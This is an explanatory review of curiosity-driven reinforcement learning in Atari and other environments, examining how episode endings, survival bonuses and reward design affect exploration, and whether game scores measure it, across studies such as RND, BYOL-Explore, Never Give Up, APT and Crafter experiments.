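The learning algorithm then has to treat the same game over in two ways. Burda and colleagues solve this by giving the value function two outputs, or heads. The total return is the sum of the score return and the curiosity return, so each head can learn one of them:

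V = V_E + V_I

Here V_E is the value of future score rewards and V_I is the value of future curiosity rewards. Suppose the agent's last step earns no points and a curiosity reward of 0.2, and the opening screen of the next game has a score value of 5 and a curiosity value of 43. The score head's target is 0, because score rewards after game over don't count. With a discount factor of 0.99, the curiosity head's target is 0.2 + 0.99 × 43, or about 42.8. A single head would output only the opening screen's total value of 48, so the algorithm could not drop the 5 and keep the 43.

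The algorithm also calculates a separate advantage for each stream and adds the two together to update the policy. The two heads can use different discount factors. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for training teams of agents, likewise computes the advantages for the score and the RND bonus separately and then sums them.

Burda and colleagues compared agents whose score and curiosity returns both stopped at game over with agents whose curiosity returns continued past it. The second group again found more rooms, but the difference was smaller than with curiosity alone, and the average scores were similar. Using two value heads did not help by itself, since a single head did slightly better when both returns were episodic.

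Burda and colleagues think the gap narrowed because the score helps an agent keep useful behaviour. Another likely reason is that the score return stopped at game over for every agent in this comparison. An agent that expects more points loses them by dying, even if its curiosity return continues.

Raising the discount factor for curiosity from 0.99 to 0.999 makes agents look further ahead. Agents trained without the score found more rooms with the higher value, but agents trained with the score performed worse. Burda and colleagues note the conflict but do not explain it.

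### More rooms with returns that stop

In *BYOL-Explore* (2022), Guo, Thakoor and colleagues tested DeepMind's curiosity method of the same name on Montezuma's Revenge without the score. The agents found more than 20 rooms on average, compared with 17 in the best published RND results. Their curiosity returns stopped at game over, whereas the published RND returns continued past it. Guo and colleagues accept that an agent with non-episodic returns is less averse to risk, so they consider their own setting harder.

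BYOL-Explore rewards an agent for its errors in predicting features of future screens. A slowly updated copy of the agent's network computes those features, so they improve as the agent learns. The agent predicts up to eight steps ahead from its memory of past screens and actions. Its reward for reaching a screen is the sum of its errors in all earlier predictions about that screen.

The two experiments differ in much more than how they treat game over:

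| | RND, 2018 | BYOL-Explore, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity return | Continues after game over | Stops at game over |
| What the network predicts | A fixed random network's output on the latest screen | Learned features of future screens |
| Below-average rewards | Kept | Set to zero |
| Policy's memory of earlier play | None beyond the last few screens, by default | Recurrent network |
| Chance that the game repeats the last action | 25% | None |
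| Learning algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Runs | 5 | 3 |

The treatment of below-average rewards affects the Alice argument. BYOL-Explore divides each reward by a standard deviation, subtracts the running average and sets negative results to zero. Suppose that, before the subtraction, a safe place gives a reward of 0.8 per step and a new room gives 3, and that the average is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe place is worth 80 and the new room 300, so an episodic agent should accept a risk of death of up to 73% to reach the room. After the subtraction, the safe place is worth nothing and the new room 200, so the agent should try to reach the room if it has any chance of success.

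The rewards are still never negative, so BYOL-Explore doesn't give its agent a reason to seek death. But it removes most of the survival bonus from familiar places, where that bonus would most discourage exploration. Guo and colleagues introduced the step for another reason, to focus the agent on the largest prediction errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that also learned from the score reached a best average of 13,518 with this step and 5,093 without it. The step may have helped by making agents less cautious, but the better focus could equally explain the gap.

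Memory may also matter. Guo and colleagues trained RND agents with returns that stopped at game over. These agents found fewer rooms than the published ones, consistent with the Alice argument, but RND agents with recurrent policies matched the published result. A better policy network can apparently make up for exploration lost to the done signal, but it doesn't necessarily prevent that loss. When Burda and colleagues combined curiosity with the score, non-episodic curiosity returns gave a larger advantage to recurrent policies than to policies without memory.

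BYOL-Explore also had an easier game to learn, because its actions always took effect. Jarrett and colleagues tested it with sticky actions, at a stated repeat rate of 10%, and it made almost no progress with curiosity alone. It earned reward from randomness it could never learn to predict, as did the agent that moved back and forth between two rooms in the 2018 experiments.

Jarrett and colleagues fixed this with BYOL-Hindsight, which learns after each step to summarise the part of the outcome that was due to chance. It gives this summary to the predictor, so the agent gets little reward for failing to predict chance events. With sticky actions, BYOL-Hindsight still found most of the rooms, even in the episodic setting, but about 25% fewer than without them. If it found a little over 20 without them, as BYOL-Explore did, it would have found about 15 or 16 with them. It would then no longer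 lead non-episodic RND, which found 17 despite a higher rate of repeated actions.

Guo and colleagues also tested curiosity alone on nine other difficult Atari games. Counting Montezuma's Revenge, BYOL-Explore beat the average human score in three of the ten. Its most striking result was in Q*bert, where it scored 200,081 points against a human average of 13,455. If these returns also stopped at game over, the agent had a survival bonus, and the live-long agent scored 17,074 in Q*bert with that bonus alone. Beating the human average in Q*bert is therefore weak evidence of curiosity, but a score more than ten times the live-long agent's is harder to explain by survival.

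BYOL-Explore shows that a curious agent can explore Montezuma's Revenge well without non-episodic returns. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that such returns help when everything else stays the same, because Guo and colleagues report no BYOL-Explore agents whose returns continued after game over. Those agents might have found the remaining rooms sooner or gained nothing. For now, the 2018 comparison is more direct evidence, but it covers only one game and one kind of curiosity reward.

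## Does a high game score show that a curious agent explored?

Survival alone is unlikely to explain BYOL-Explore's 200,081 points in Q*bert, but the score doesn't show how much of the game the agent explored. A curious agent can score by finding new things, by staying alive or by picking up points on its way to somewhere new. Researchers who measured exploration directly found that it rises with the score in some games but is only weakly related to it in others.

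### Three routes from curiosity to points

In some games, the event that surprises the agent also earns points. Breaking a brick in Breakout both changes the wall and raises the score, so an agent can hardly see new patterns of bricks without scoring.

In a game that offers something to shoot every few seconds, an agent can also raise its score just by living longer, even if it never sees anything new. The live-long agents, which were rewarded only for surviving, outscored mediocre demonstrators in several games.

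Finally, a designer can place points on the way to new content. Coins and enemies line Mario's path through a level, so an agent heading for unfamiliar areas also earns points.

A game's score is the number of steps the agent survives multiplied by its average points per step. Suppose a random agent survives 500 steps at 0.1 points per step and scores 50. A curious agent could score 200 by surviving 2,000 steps at the same rate, or by surviving 500 steps at 0.4 points per step. Burda and colleagues plotted scores and episode lengths for eight Atari games and Mario but did not report points per step.

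Even that figure would not settle the matter in Breakout, where returning the ball both keeps the agent alive and breaks bricks. An experimenter would have to change the game or the way of scoring it:

| Route to points | Example | A change that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The surprising event itself scores | Breaking bricks in Breakout | Award the points but leave the picture of the wall unchanged |
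| A longer life brings more points | Shooting enemies in Beam Rider | Count points over a fixed number of steps, however often the agent dies |
| Points lie on the way to new content | Crossing a level in Mario | Move the points to places the agent already knows |

Burda and colleagues report none of these tests.

### The game-design explanation

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and score often agree because people designed the games. They compare game designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners, and say designers are very good at guiding a player through a task. The argument needs four premises:

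- The game shows new content to a player who makes progress.
- It awards points for the same progress.
- What is new to a human player is also hard for the agent to predict.
- The agent can learn to reach new content by following its prediction errors.

Burda and colleagues support the claim about designers by citing writing on game design, but they did not measure how the 48 Atari games introduce new content. The claim fits Mario well but sports games badly. Ice Hockey takes place on the same rink throughout, and in Pong the curious agents kept the ball in play instead of winning.

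The curious agent did badly in both Ice Hockey and Atlantis. A mismatch between points and surprises seems a likelier reason than inefficient exploration, since an earlier classification, reproduced in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), lists both games as easy to explore.

The explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any score. Its supporters can take a high score as evidence that the designer aligned points with novelty and still treat a low score as an exception. For a fair test, researchers would rate how closely each game's points follow its new content before training any agents, then check whether the ratings predicted the scores.

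The explanation would be weaker if curious agents scored just as well in games with low ratings, or if agents rewarded only for survival matched the curious agents' scores under the same training. For a single game, the clearest counterexample would be a curious agent that saw far more than a random player without scoring more, and this has happened in Seaquest.

### Comparing scores with what agents saw

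Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded what seven agents saw during 100 million frames of each of three Atari games. They shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels, then counted how often each picture appeared. From these counts they calculated the input entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the agent's time spent on picture i. An agent that divides its time equally among 1,000 pictures has an entropy of 6.9, and one with ten times as many pictures has an entropy of 9.2.

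The table does not include an agent that did nothing. "Next-screen error" is the curiosity reward from 2017. Scores are in points per step, so surviving longer does not raise them by itself.

| Reward used in training | Breakout score | Breakout entropy | Seaquest score | Seaquest entropy | Montezuma score | Montezuma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.007 | 7.9 | 0.155 | 12.4 | 0.0003 | 7.2 |
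| Next-screen error | 0.070 | 16.2 | 0.179 | 16.7 | 0 | 7.9 |
| RND | 0.079 | 16.0 | 0.142 | 17.0 | 0.216 | 8.4 |
| Game score | 0.058 | 15.1 | 0.764 | 12.7 | 0.0003 | 7.2 |
| Score and next-screen error | 0.130 | 16.6 | 1.738 | 14.6 | 1.062 | 7.1 |
| Score and RND | 0.074 | 15.0 | 1.099 | 15.7 | 4.237 | 7.5 |

In Breakout, the score is a good indicator of how much an agent saw. The two agents trained on curiosity alone saw far more than the random player and scored about ten times as much per step.

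In Seaquest, the curious agents' entropy was equivalent to seeing 70 to 100 times as many pictures as the random player, but they scored about the same. The agent trained only on the score earned five times as many points as the random player but saw barely more variety. The score in Seaquest is therefore poor evidence of whether an agent explored.

Across all 26 combinations of agent and environment, the correlation between entropy and score was 0.54. It was 0.85 in Breakout, 0.28 in Seaquest and 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. These single-game figures are not statistically significant because each covers only seven agents. In a Minecraft task, the correlation was 0.98, but this mostly reflects the difference between one agent that did nothing and the other four, which had almost the same score.

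Entropy, too, can be high for reasons other than exploration. Seaquest's enemies appear at random, so an agent could see many different arrangements just by staying alive. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest entropy, probably because moving the camera produces many different pictures.

One result supports the game-design explanation. Matusch and colleagues measured how much the pictures each agent saw overlapped with those seen by human players. Entropy had a correlation of 0.89 with this overlap, much higher than its correlation with the score, though the figure fell to 0.77 with a different measure of overlap. Curiosity may therefore lead agents to the parts of a game that people visit, even when it earns them few points.

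The number of rooms or levels an agent finds is easier to interpret than entropy, but not every game has rooms or levels. In Montezuma's Revenge, curious agents found most of the rooms without consistently scoring well.

More recent work on reward-free agents often leaves out the game score. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) counted the distinct positions that simulated robots reached in mazes and those to which a robot arm moved a cube. A robot that survives for 1,000 steps by standing in one place adds only one position to the count. Their agents were rewarded for reaching states from which the future was hard to predict. These agents covered more positions than agents trained with RND or next-screen error, and a humanoid robot learned to escape a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall.

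### Do exploration bonuses raise scores across Atari?

If more exploration usually led to more points, an extra reward for exploring should help agents that already learn from the score. Taïga and colleagues tested this on 60 Atari games. They used one learning algorithm throughout, an improved version of DQN called Rainbow, and gave it the reward

r = score reward + β × exploration bonus

where β sets the size of the bonus. Two of the four bonuses estimated how often the agent had seen similar screens, and the others were next-screen error and RND. The main comparison was with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes acts at random. After early training, the chance of a random action was only 1%.

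The bonuses made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, where three of the four averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames. They had no visible benefit across six other games that are hard to explore and seldom give points, and ε-greedy did clearly better in Gravitar. Across the full set of games, bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by a roughly equal amount in others. Methods that did better in Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse elsewhere.

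The table gives some of the scores after 50 million frames. The visit-count bonus is the one based on a model called CTS.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND bonus | Visit-count bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 |
| Breakout | 48.3 | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 62.0 | 4.6 |

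Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which could have made them too strong for easier games, so they retuned two of the bonuses on five other games. The overall result stayed the same. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge.

These results don't contradict the 2018 curiosity study, because the agents here also learned from the score. If points already lead an agent to new content, as the game-design explanation holds, a novelty bonus adds little. Taïga and colleagues also suggest that Rainbow can learn from rare events without a bonus because it replays important experiences more often. But if an agent can score well with ε-greedy exploration, taking 1% of its actions at random, a good score is weak evidence of unusual exploration. It is stronger evidence in Montezuma's Revenge, where ε-greedy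 does badly.

The test also combined the bonus and the score in one reward, so RND could not treat their returns differently at game over. In an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used only RND's bonus and omitted other techniques critical to RND's performance.

Later bonuses have done better on the hard games. In *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023), an agent with a bonus called RECODE reached superhuman scores in all eight hard-exploration games tested. That is good evidence that bonuses can help where points are hard to find, but it doesn't show that they help in easier games. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) warn in *Minding Motivation* that an agent can pursue an intrinsic reward at the expense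 of playing properly, and say the extent of this problem is largely unknown.

### People and agents in an open world

An experimenter can also choose a game where the score matters less. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares people with agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools, fight enemies and keep themselves fed and rested.

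The researchers analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older. Each person could play for up to 20 minutes, with no visible score and no instructions about what to achieve. The researchers also trained two kinds of curious agent, one rewarded for crossing from familiar to unfamiliar states and the other for visiting a wide variety of states. Of two other kinds of agent, one learned from an extrinsic reward and the other acted at random. Each trained agent had a million steps of experience, and the researchers repeated the training 13 times.

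They measured exploration in five ways, some of which depend more on survival than others:

| Measure | What it counts | Combines progress from different lives? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean achievement | Average share of achievements unlocked per episode | No |
| Map coverage | Average share of the map visited per episode | No |
| Overall achievement | Share of achievements unlocked at least once | Yes |
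| Breadth | Achievements unlocked level by level, up to and including the first incomplete level | Yes |
| Depth | How advanced the most difficult achievement was | Yes |

If a player unlocks one achievement, dies, and unlocks a different one in the next episode, the overall total is two achievements but the average per episode is one. A player who unlocked both in a single episode would average two, so the average favours survival even when the discoveries are the same.

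Staying alive is also necessary for some discoveries. A player must meet the prerequisites for an advanced achievement within one episode, for example by collecting enough wood to build a crafting table. Death removes everything the player is carrying, so the player has to start again.

But death in Crafter also leads to a newly generated world, which gives the player unfamiliar terrain to explore, unlike a reset in Breakout. A curious agent might therefore lose little reward by dying, even though it loses its tools. Dying can even be a way to explore. One player said, "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) found that deadly hazards in small grid worlds affect how well different exploration strategies work.

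Adults did better on average than the curious agents on all five measures. The agents trained on the extrinsic reward beat the curious agents on most of them and matched the adults on mean achievement. The extrinsic reward gave 1 point for each new achievement in an episode, which is almost exactly what the mean score measures, so this result doesn't show that pursuing a score is generally a better way to explore. The reward also added or subtracted 0.1 when the agent's health rose or fell, which encouraged it to stay alive. Lidayan and colleagues do not report how long the agents survived, so the effect of this encouragement is unclear.

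The comparison with people is also limited because most participants had played video games before, and 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, so they already knew things that the agents had to discover. The agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance.

Human players who explored more successfully also encountered a greater variety of states and had more influence over what happened next. Information gain, which here meant trying actions the player had seldom tried in the same situation, was not consistently related to success. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can score high on it by trying many actions that have no effect.

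### When the most curious policy misses the answer

A high curiosity reward does not prove exploration either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) defines exploration by what a policy's history reveals about experiences the agent did not have. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a fixed procedure can turn A's history into a convincing imitation of B's. The procedure may use random numbers, but it must work in every world the agent might be in, without any input specifying which one is real.

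The error in the imitation is

δ(A, B) = inf_G sup_W d(G(A_W), B_W)

Here A_W and B_W are the probabilities of the histories that the two policies produce in world W, and G is the procedure. The distance d is 0 if the imitation has the same probabilities as the original, and 1 if the two have no histories in common. The formula gives the error of the best procedure in the world where it does worst. A explores at least as well as B if, for any finite history of B, A can make this error as small as desired by collecting data for long enough.

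Viteri and colleagues illustrate the definition with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. It works as follows:

1. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with its display.
2. If the agent inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off.
3. If it plays, the display responds to its button presses with random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that produces them, so they reveal nothing about the alarm.
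4. The agent can hear the alarm in either case.

Inspecting is strictly better exploration than playing, because an agent that inspects can simulate the history of one that plays, but not the other way around. The inspecting agent generates the display's output with the known rule and copies what it heard from the alarm. After 1,000 moments of silence, an agent that played cannot distinguish an alarm that will never ring from one that is about to ring. Any procedure it uses to reproduce the inspection's answer will be wrong at least half the time in one of these two cases.

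A count-based reward nevertheless favours playing over inspecting. The agent can receive four possible observations, and it earns 1/√(N + 1) for one it has already received N times. After inspecting, it sees the same blank observation almost every time, so its total over 100 steps is at most about 20. If it plays, it can divide its steps among more of the observations and earn about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this reward skips the inspection.

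Rewarding prediction error has the same result. The error is measured by surprisal, −log₂ q, where q is the probability the agent gave to what it observed. The first observation gives an average reward of 2 bits whether the agent inspects or plays. After that, each response from the active display gives another bit, because it is one of two equally likely outcomes, while a blank display gives nothing. For every discount factor between 0 and 1, the agent plays under all optimal policies, much as an agent might stay in front of a television showing random noise.

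An agent rewarded for information gain, measured by how much its beliefs about the world change, does inspect for any such discount factor. Without discounting, however, every policy gets the same total of 2 bits over an endless run, because even an agent that played gradually becomes convinced by the long silence that the alarm will never ring. This happens because there are infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero initial probability, total information gain always rises when exploration strictly improves.

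These results describe optimal policies, which a trained agent may not find. The agent may also discover more during training than it would by following its final policy. If it could restart the same machine many times, it would probably try inspecting at least once, and the learning algorithm could keep the answer even if the agent later chose to play every time. Viteri and colleagues therefore do not claim that agents trained on these rewards will fail to explore. The example also does not show how often an Atari game offers a similar choice between learning something useful and watching something unpredictable.

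## How do later reward-free experiments handle episode ends?

Researchers who say they trained an agent without reward usually mean they withheld the score. They may still have given the agent the done signal, and their papers do not always say so. Of four such projects from 2019 to 2021, two list settings that end the episode at every lost life, and one tested how much an agent learns from survival alone.

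*Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) rewarded agents for gaining control over parts of the screen. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) rewarded them for reaching states unlike those earlier in the same episode. Its main agent also learned from the score, but the researchers ran a version without it on eight Atari games. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) introduced APT, which trains an agent on novelty for 250 million steps and then fine-tunes it on the score for 100,000. *APS* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) extended APT by also having the agent learn a range of behaviours to choose from later.

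| Study | Headline result | Treatment of episode ends | Constant-reward control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Mega-Reward | Well above professional players in 7 of 18 Atari games | Not stated | None |
| Badia and colleagues, Never Give Up without the score | Above the human average across five games with frequent points | Empties the novelty memory at the start of each episode | Not among the ablations |
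| Liu and Abbeel, APT | Human level in 12 of 57 games after fine-tuning | Ends at each lost life, training phase not stated | Yes, in Ms. Pac-Man |
| Liu and Abbeel, APS | Above human level in 15 of 57 games after fine-tuning | Ends at each lost life, training phase not stated | None |

Song and colleagues say only that they prepared the games as in the 2018 curiosity study and the DQN work. The 2018 study ignored episode ends, while the DQN developers ended training episodes at every lost life, so it is unclear which approach Song and colleagues followed.

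### Ending the episode at each lost life

The settings for APT and APS both include the line "Terminal on loss of life: True". In the same lists, settings that differ between pre-training and fine-tuning are labeled by phase. This one has no label, so it probably applies to both.

APT's reward makes the setting important. A network turns each screen into a short list of numbers, z, and the program finds the k most similar lists in a batch of the agent's experience. The reward is

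r = log(1 + average of ‖z − zⱼ‖ᵈ)

where zⱼ is one of those neighbours and d is the length of the list. The logarithm of a number that is at least 1 is never negative, so the reward isn't either. Liu and Abbeel then divide it by a running estimate of its own mean, which keeps the average close to 1 however familiar the game becomes. If the return stops at a lost life, the agent in effect receives the live-long reward of 1 per step with a novelty signal on top.

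APT is also the one project with a direct test of that bonus. In Ms. Pac-Man, Liu and Abbeel replaced the novelty reward with a constant positive one, which they call a "do not die" signal. A constant reward can discourage death only if the return stops there, so the done signal must have reached this agent during pre-training. They shortened the pre-training to 5 million steps and averaged three runs. Before any fine-tuning, the agents scored as follows:

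| Agent in Ms. Pac-Man | Score |
|---|---|
| Random player | 307.3 |
| Constant positive reward | 363.7 |
| APT's novelty reward | 687.1 |

The survival reward produced about 15% of APT's gain over random play. The APT agent also visited nearly 27 times as many distinct states of the console's memory. Survival evidently explains little of APT's early progress in this game. But the test covers only one game, with a fiftieth of the usual pre-training, and the live-long agents' results varied widely between games.

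APS adds a second term to the novelty reward. It draws a random direction w and rewards the agent for states whose features point the same way. This term lies between −1 and 1, so the total reward can fall below zero in familiar places, which makes the survival bonus less certain than in APT.

Liu and Abbeel also tested APS without fine-tuning. Its average score over 26 games fell only from 99 to 81, on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100. But this version still used the game score from up to ten episodes to choose the direction w that suited the game, so even these results depend on reward.

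### A reward for control

Mega-Reward works differently. Song and colleagues divide the screen into 16 squares and estimate how far the agent's past actions influence each one. In Breakout, the agent controls the paddle directly and, once it has hit the ball, the ball as well. The reward is the change in total control, C:

rₜ = Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁

If C goes from 3 to 5, then to 4 and 6, the rewards are 2, −1 and 2, which add up to the overall change in C, 3. A long stretch at a steady level of control earns no reward, so there is no built-in survival bonus, even if the return stops at death.

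Stopping the return at death can make death attractive. Song and colleagues report that the method fails in games that end with a few seconds of flashing screen. The agent makes the whole screen change by killing itself, and the program counts this as control over everything on it. If the return stops at that point, the agent keeps the gain and is not penalized for losing control afterwards.

In 2018, OpenAI's researchers suspected that their curious agent pursued strikes in Bowling because the scoreboard flashed. Song and colleagues also covered the score on the screen, and an agent rewarded for next-screen prediction error still reached 156 points in Bowling, against 161 for the usual human benchmark and 23 for a random player. The flashing may therefore have mattered less than OpenAI's researchers thought. But the score may not have been completely covered, because in a worked example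 from Pong, Song and colleagues list the displayed score among the things the agent controls.

They also warn that, in any such evaluation, an agent trained without the game's score would probably do worse than a random player if someone reversed the score's sign.

### Comparing the scores with survival alone

The live-long agents, rewarded only for surviving, are a rough control for the other projects. A dash means the study did not report the game under these conditions.

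| Game | Live-long | Mega-Reward | Never Give Up without the score | APT, fine-tuned | APS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,584 | 1,363 | 6,400 | 3,487 | 4,981 |
| Breakout | 68.9 | 225.3 | 383 | 10.9 | 19.1 |
| Pong | −5.3 | −3.3 | −8.4 | −8.0 | 12.5 |
| Q*bert | 17,074 | – | 28,100 | 17,671 | 19,271 |
| Seaquest | 1 | 645 | – | 2,117 | 4,210 |

Never Give Up trained on 35 billion frames, far more than the live-long agents' 50 million. Individual APT scores need some caution too, because the same list of results includes an APT score of −56.5 in Bowling, a game without negative scores.

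On Q*bert, however, APT and APS both beat the human benchmark by about the same margin as an agent that only tried to stay alive. Liu and Abbeel found that resetting APT's final layers before fine-tuning cut its Q*bert score from 17,671 to 2,138. Most of the score therefore depended on behaviour the agent had learned before it saw any points, and avoiding death could be a large part of it.

Scores in Seaquest are better evidence that an agent learned more than how to survive, because the live-long agent scored almost nothing in that game. Mega-Reward scored 645 points there without being trained on the score.

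Badia and colleagues attribute their agent's 383 points in Breakout to an exploratory policy that "learns to survive". They take its above-human average over five games as a sign that curiosity and game scores align. On a scale where a human scores 100, however, the agent scored about 1,320 in Breakout, roughly two-thirds of its total for the five games. It scored below the human level in Pong and Beam Rider.

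### True endings and time limits

Experiments with simulated robots often avoid the problem by making every episode the same length. In the DeepMind Control Suite, on which Liu and Abbeel also tested APT, episodes normally run for a set number of steps even if the robot falls over. Because the length is fixed, an always-positive reward gives the robot no survival bonus, and falling has only physical consequences. A robot on its back may find fewer new positions, but it can try to get up.

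A fixed length means that a time limit stops every episode, and a time limit needs a different calculation from a death. Suppose the last step pays 0.5, the screen it leads to has an estimated value of 80, and the opening screen has a value of 43. With a discount factor of 0.99, the algorithm should train its value estimate towards one of these targets:

| Situation | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
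| The episode truly ended | r | 0.5 |
| A time limit stopped a run that could have continued | r + γV(last screen) | 79.7 |
| The experimenter wants returns to carry on into the next episode | r + γV(opening screen) | 43.1 |

Confusing the last two rows is a common programming mistake. Many programs restart the environment automatically and return the opening screen, so the algorithm must save the last screen before the restart. Otherwise it will use 43 where it should use 80.

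A time limit can also be a true ending. In a game with a two-minute round and a visible clock, there is no reward after time runs out, so a value of zero at that point is correct.

Episode ends can return when a robot moves on to a task. Liu and Abbeel added tasks in which a robot had to jump, reach a place or turn over, and success ended the episode. The task reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the robot lost no task reward by finishing. An always-positive novelty reward would have discouraged finishing, as in the 2017 Doom task.

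### When each episode wipes the memory

A reset lowers a curious agent's reward because the agent already knows the opening. In Never Give Up, the program forgets the opening each time. The novelty bonus is approximately

r = 1/√n

where n measures how many similar states the agent has visited in the current episode. The memory behind n starts empty in every episode. As Badia and colleagues explain, a state the agent has visited thousands of times pays as much as a completely new one, provided both are equally novel within the episode.

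It follows that dying could pay. This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result. Suppose an opening of 100 steps pays 1 per step when the memory is empty. After that, the agent has used up the novelty within reach and gets only 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its choices are worth:

| Choice | Return stops at death | Return continues after death |
|---|---|---|
| Stay alive in familiar surroundings | 10 | 10 |
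| Die now, and again whenever the opening is used up | 0 | 100 |

If the return stops when the episode ends, the agent should stay alive. If the return continues across episodes, the agent can collect 1 per step indefinitely by dying every 100 steps. A bonus with a lifelong memory prevents this.

Never Give Up includes a partial safeguard. It multiplies the episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, depending on how unfamiliar the screen is relative to everything the agent has seen in its life. If the bonus is 5 per step in new territory and 1 per step in the opening, an agent at the frontier loses about 254 out of a possible 500 by replaying the opening. This gives it a strong reason to stay alive even if its return continues past the end of the episode, but only while it can still reach new territory.

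Badia and colleagues probably gave their agents no incentive to die. They stored experience in sequences that never cross from one episode into the next, so the algorithm never trained on a death followed by the start of a new episode. Returns therefore most likely stopped at the end of each episode, which would give agents an incentive to survive. That incentive would not fade over training, because the episodic bonus does not.

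One of their experiments fits this reading. In Random Disco Maze, the agent receives no external reward and walks through a small maze whose walls change colour at every step. Touching a wall ends the episode, and the next episode has a new maze. If returns had continued past the end of an episode, death should have been especially attractive, since it brought an empty memory and an unfamiliar maze, but the agents learned to avoid the walls.

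Agents with the full method searched each branch of the maze and then backtracked. But agents that used untrained features, and others rewarded by random network distillation, avoided the walls without searching the maze. Badia and colleagues explain that "staying alive is enough", because the changing colours make the screen look new even if the agent only steps back and forth between two squares.

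### Falls that leave the memory intact

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, August 2026) uses a task in which the agent can be sent back to the start without its bonus memory being wiped. In this task, called MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path to a visible goal within 128 steps. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start, but the episode continues and the path stays the same.

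All the agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and some also received one of two bonuses, E3B or NovelD. E3B rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode. NovelD rewards a step to a state that is less familiar, over the agent's lifetime, than the one before it, but only on the first visit in an episode. The familiar opening of an episode would therefore earn little from NovelD even after the episode's memory is cleared, so NovelD should give an agent less reason to restart than E3B does.

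In one version of the task, the agent lost 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. The penalty does not change the best policy, which never leaves the path. The table shows results for two of the six network designs.

| Network | Bonus | Falls per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | None | 0 | 0% |
| GRU | E3B | 14.0 | 22% |
| GRU | NovelD | 6.1 | 16% |
| GatedDeltaNet | None | 0 | 0% |
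| GatedDeltaNet | E3B | 7.0 | 63% |
| GatedDeltaNet | NovelD | 6.7 | 66% |

Without a bonus, the agents learned to stay where they could not fall and never reached the goal in 20 million steps. This is the clearest example of caution stopping exploration altogether, and a penalty of less than a hundredth of a point was enough to cause it. In the GatedDeltaNet agents, NovelD restored learning as well as E3B did, even though its bonus was only about 0.3 times the size of the penalty for falling, so the bonuses did not work simply by outweighing the penalty.

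These agents tolerated falls while finding the path, but they couldn't refresh their bonus by falling, because a fall didn't clear their memory. To test whether agents will die for novelty, an experimenter could remove the goal reward from the same task and clear the memory at every fall. If the deduction is right, the agents should start to fall even from parts of the path they already know.

### Teaching an agent to fear death

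Some researchers explicitly build in death avoidance. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained agents in Miniworld Sidewalk, a 3D environment where an agent has to walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty, and episodes last at most 150 steps.

The experiment began with 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching the fatal boundary within three actions, and 38 of an agent moving elsewhere. A network with an external memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. During training, it compared the agent's latest three images with what it had stored and gave a probability that the agent was heading for danger. If the probability passed a threshold, the agent received a negative reward. The agent learned with PPO, and the results are averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes.

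| Agent | Average episode length | Fear reward per episode | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the agents survived about 20 steps longer than agents without fear, but with a threshold of 0.95 they died slightly sooner. The average task reward never rose above 0.001, although Sanchez and colleagues describe fear as helping agents solve the environment. Earlier methods that started from a known good policy reached 0.769. Some agents learned from the fear signal to avoid the street, but they did not learn from it to reach the goal.

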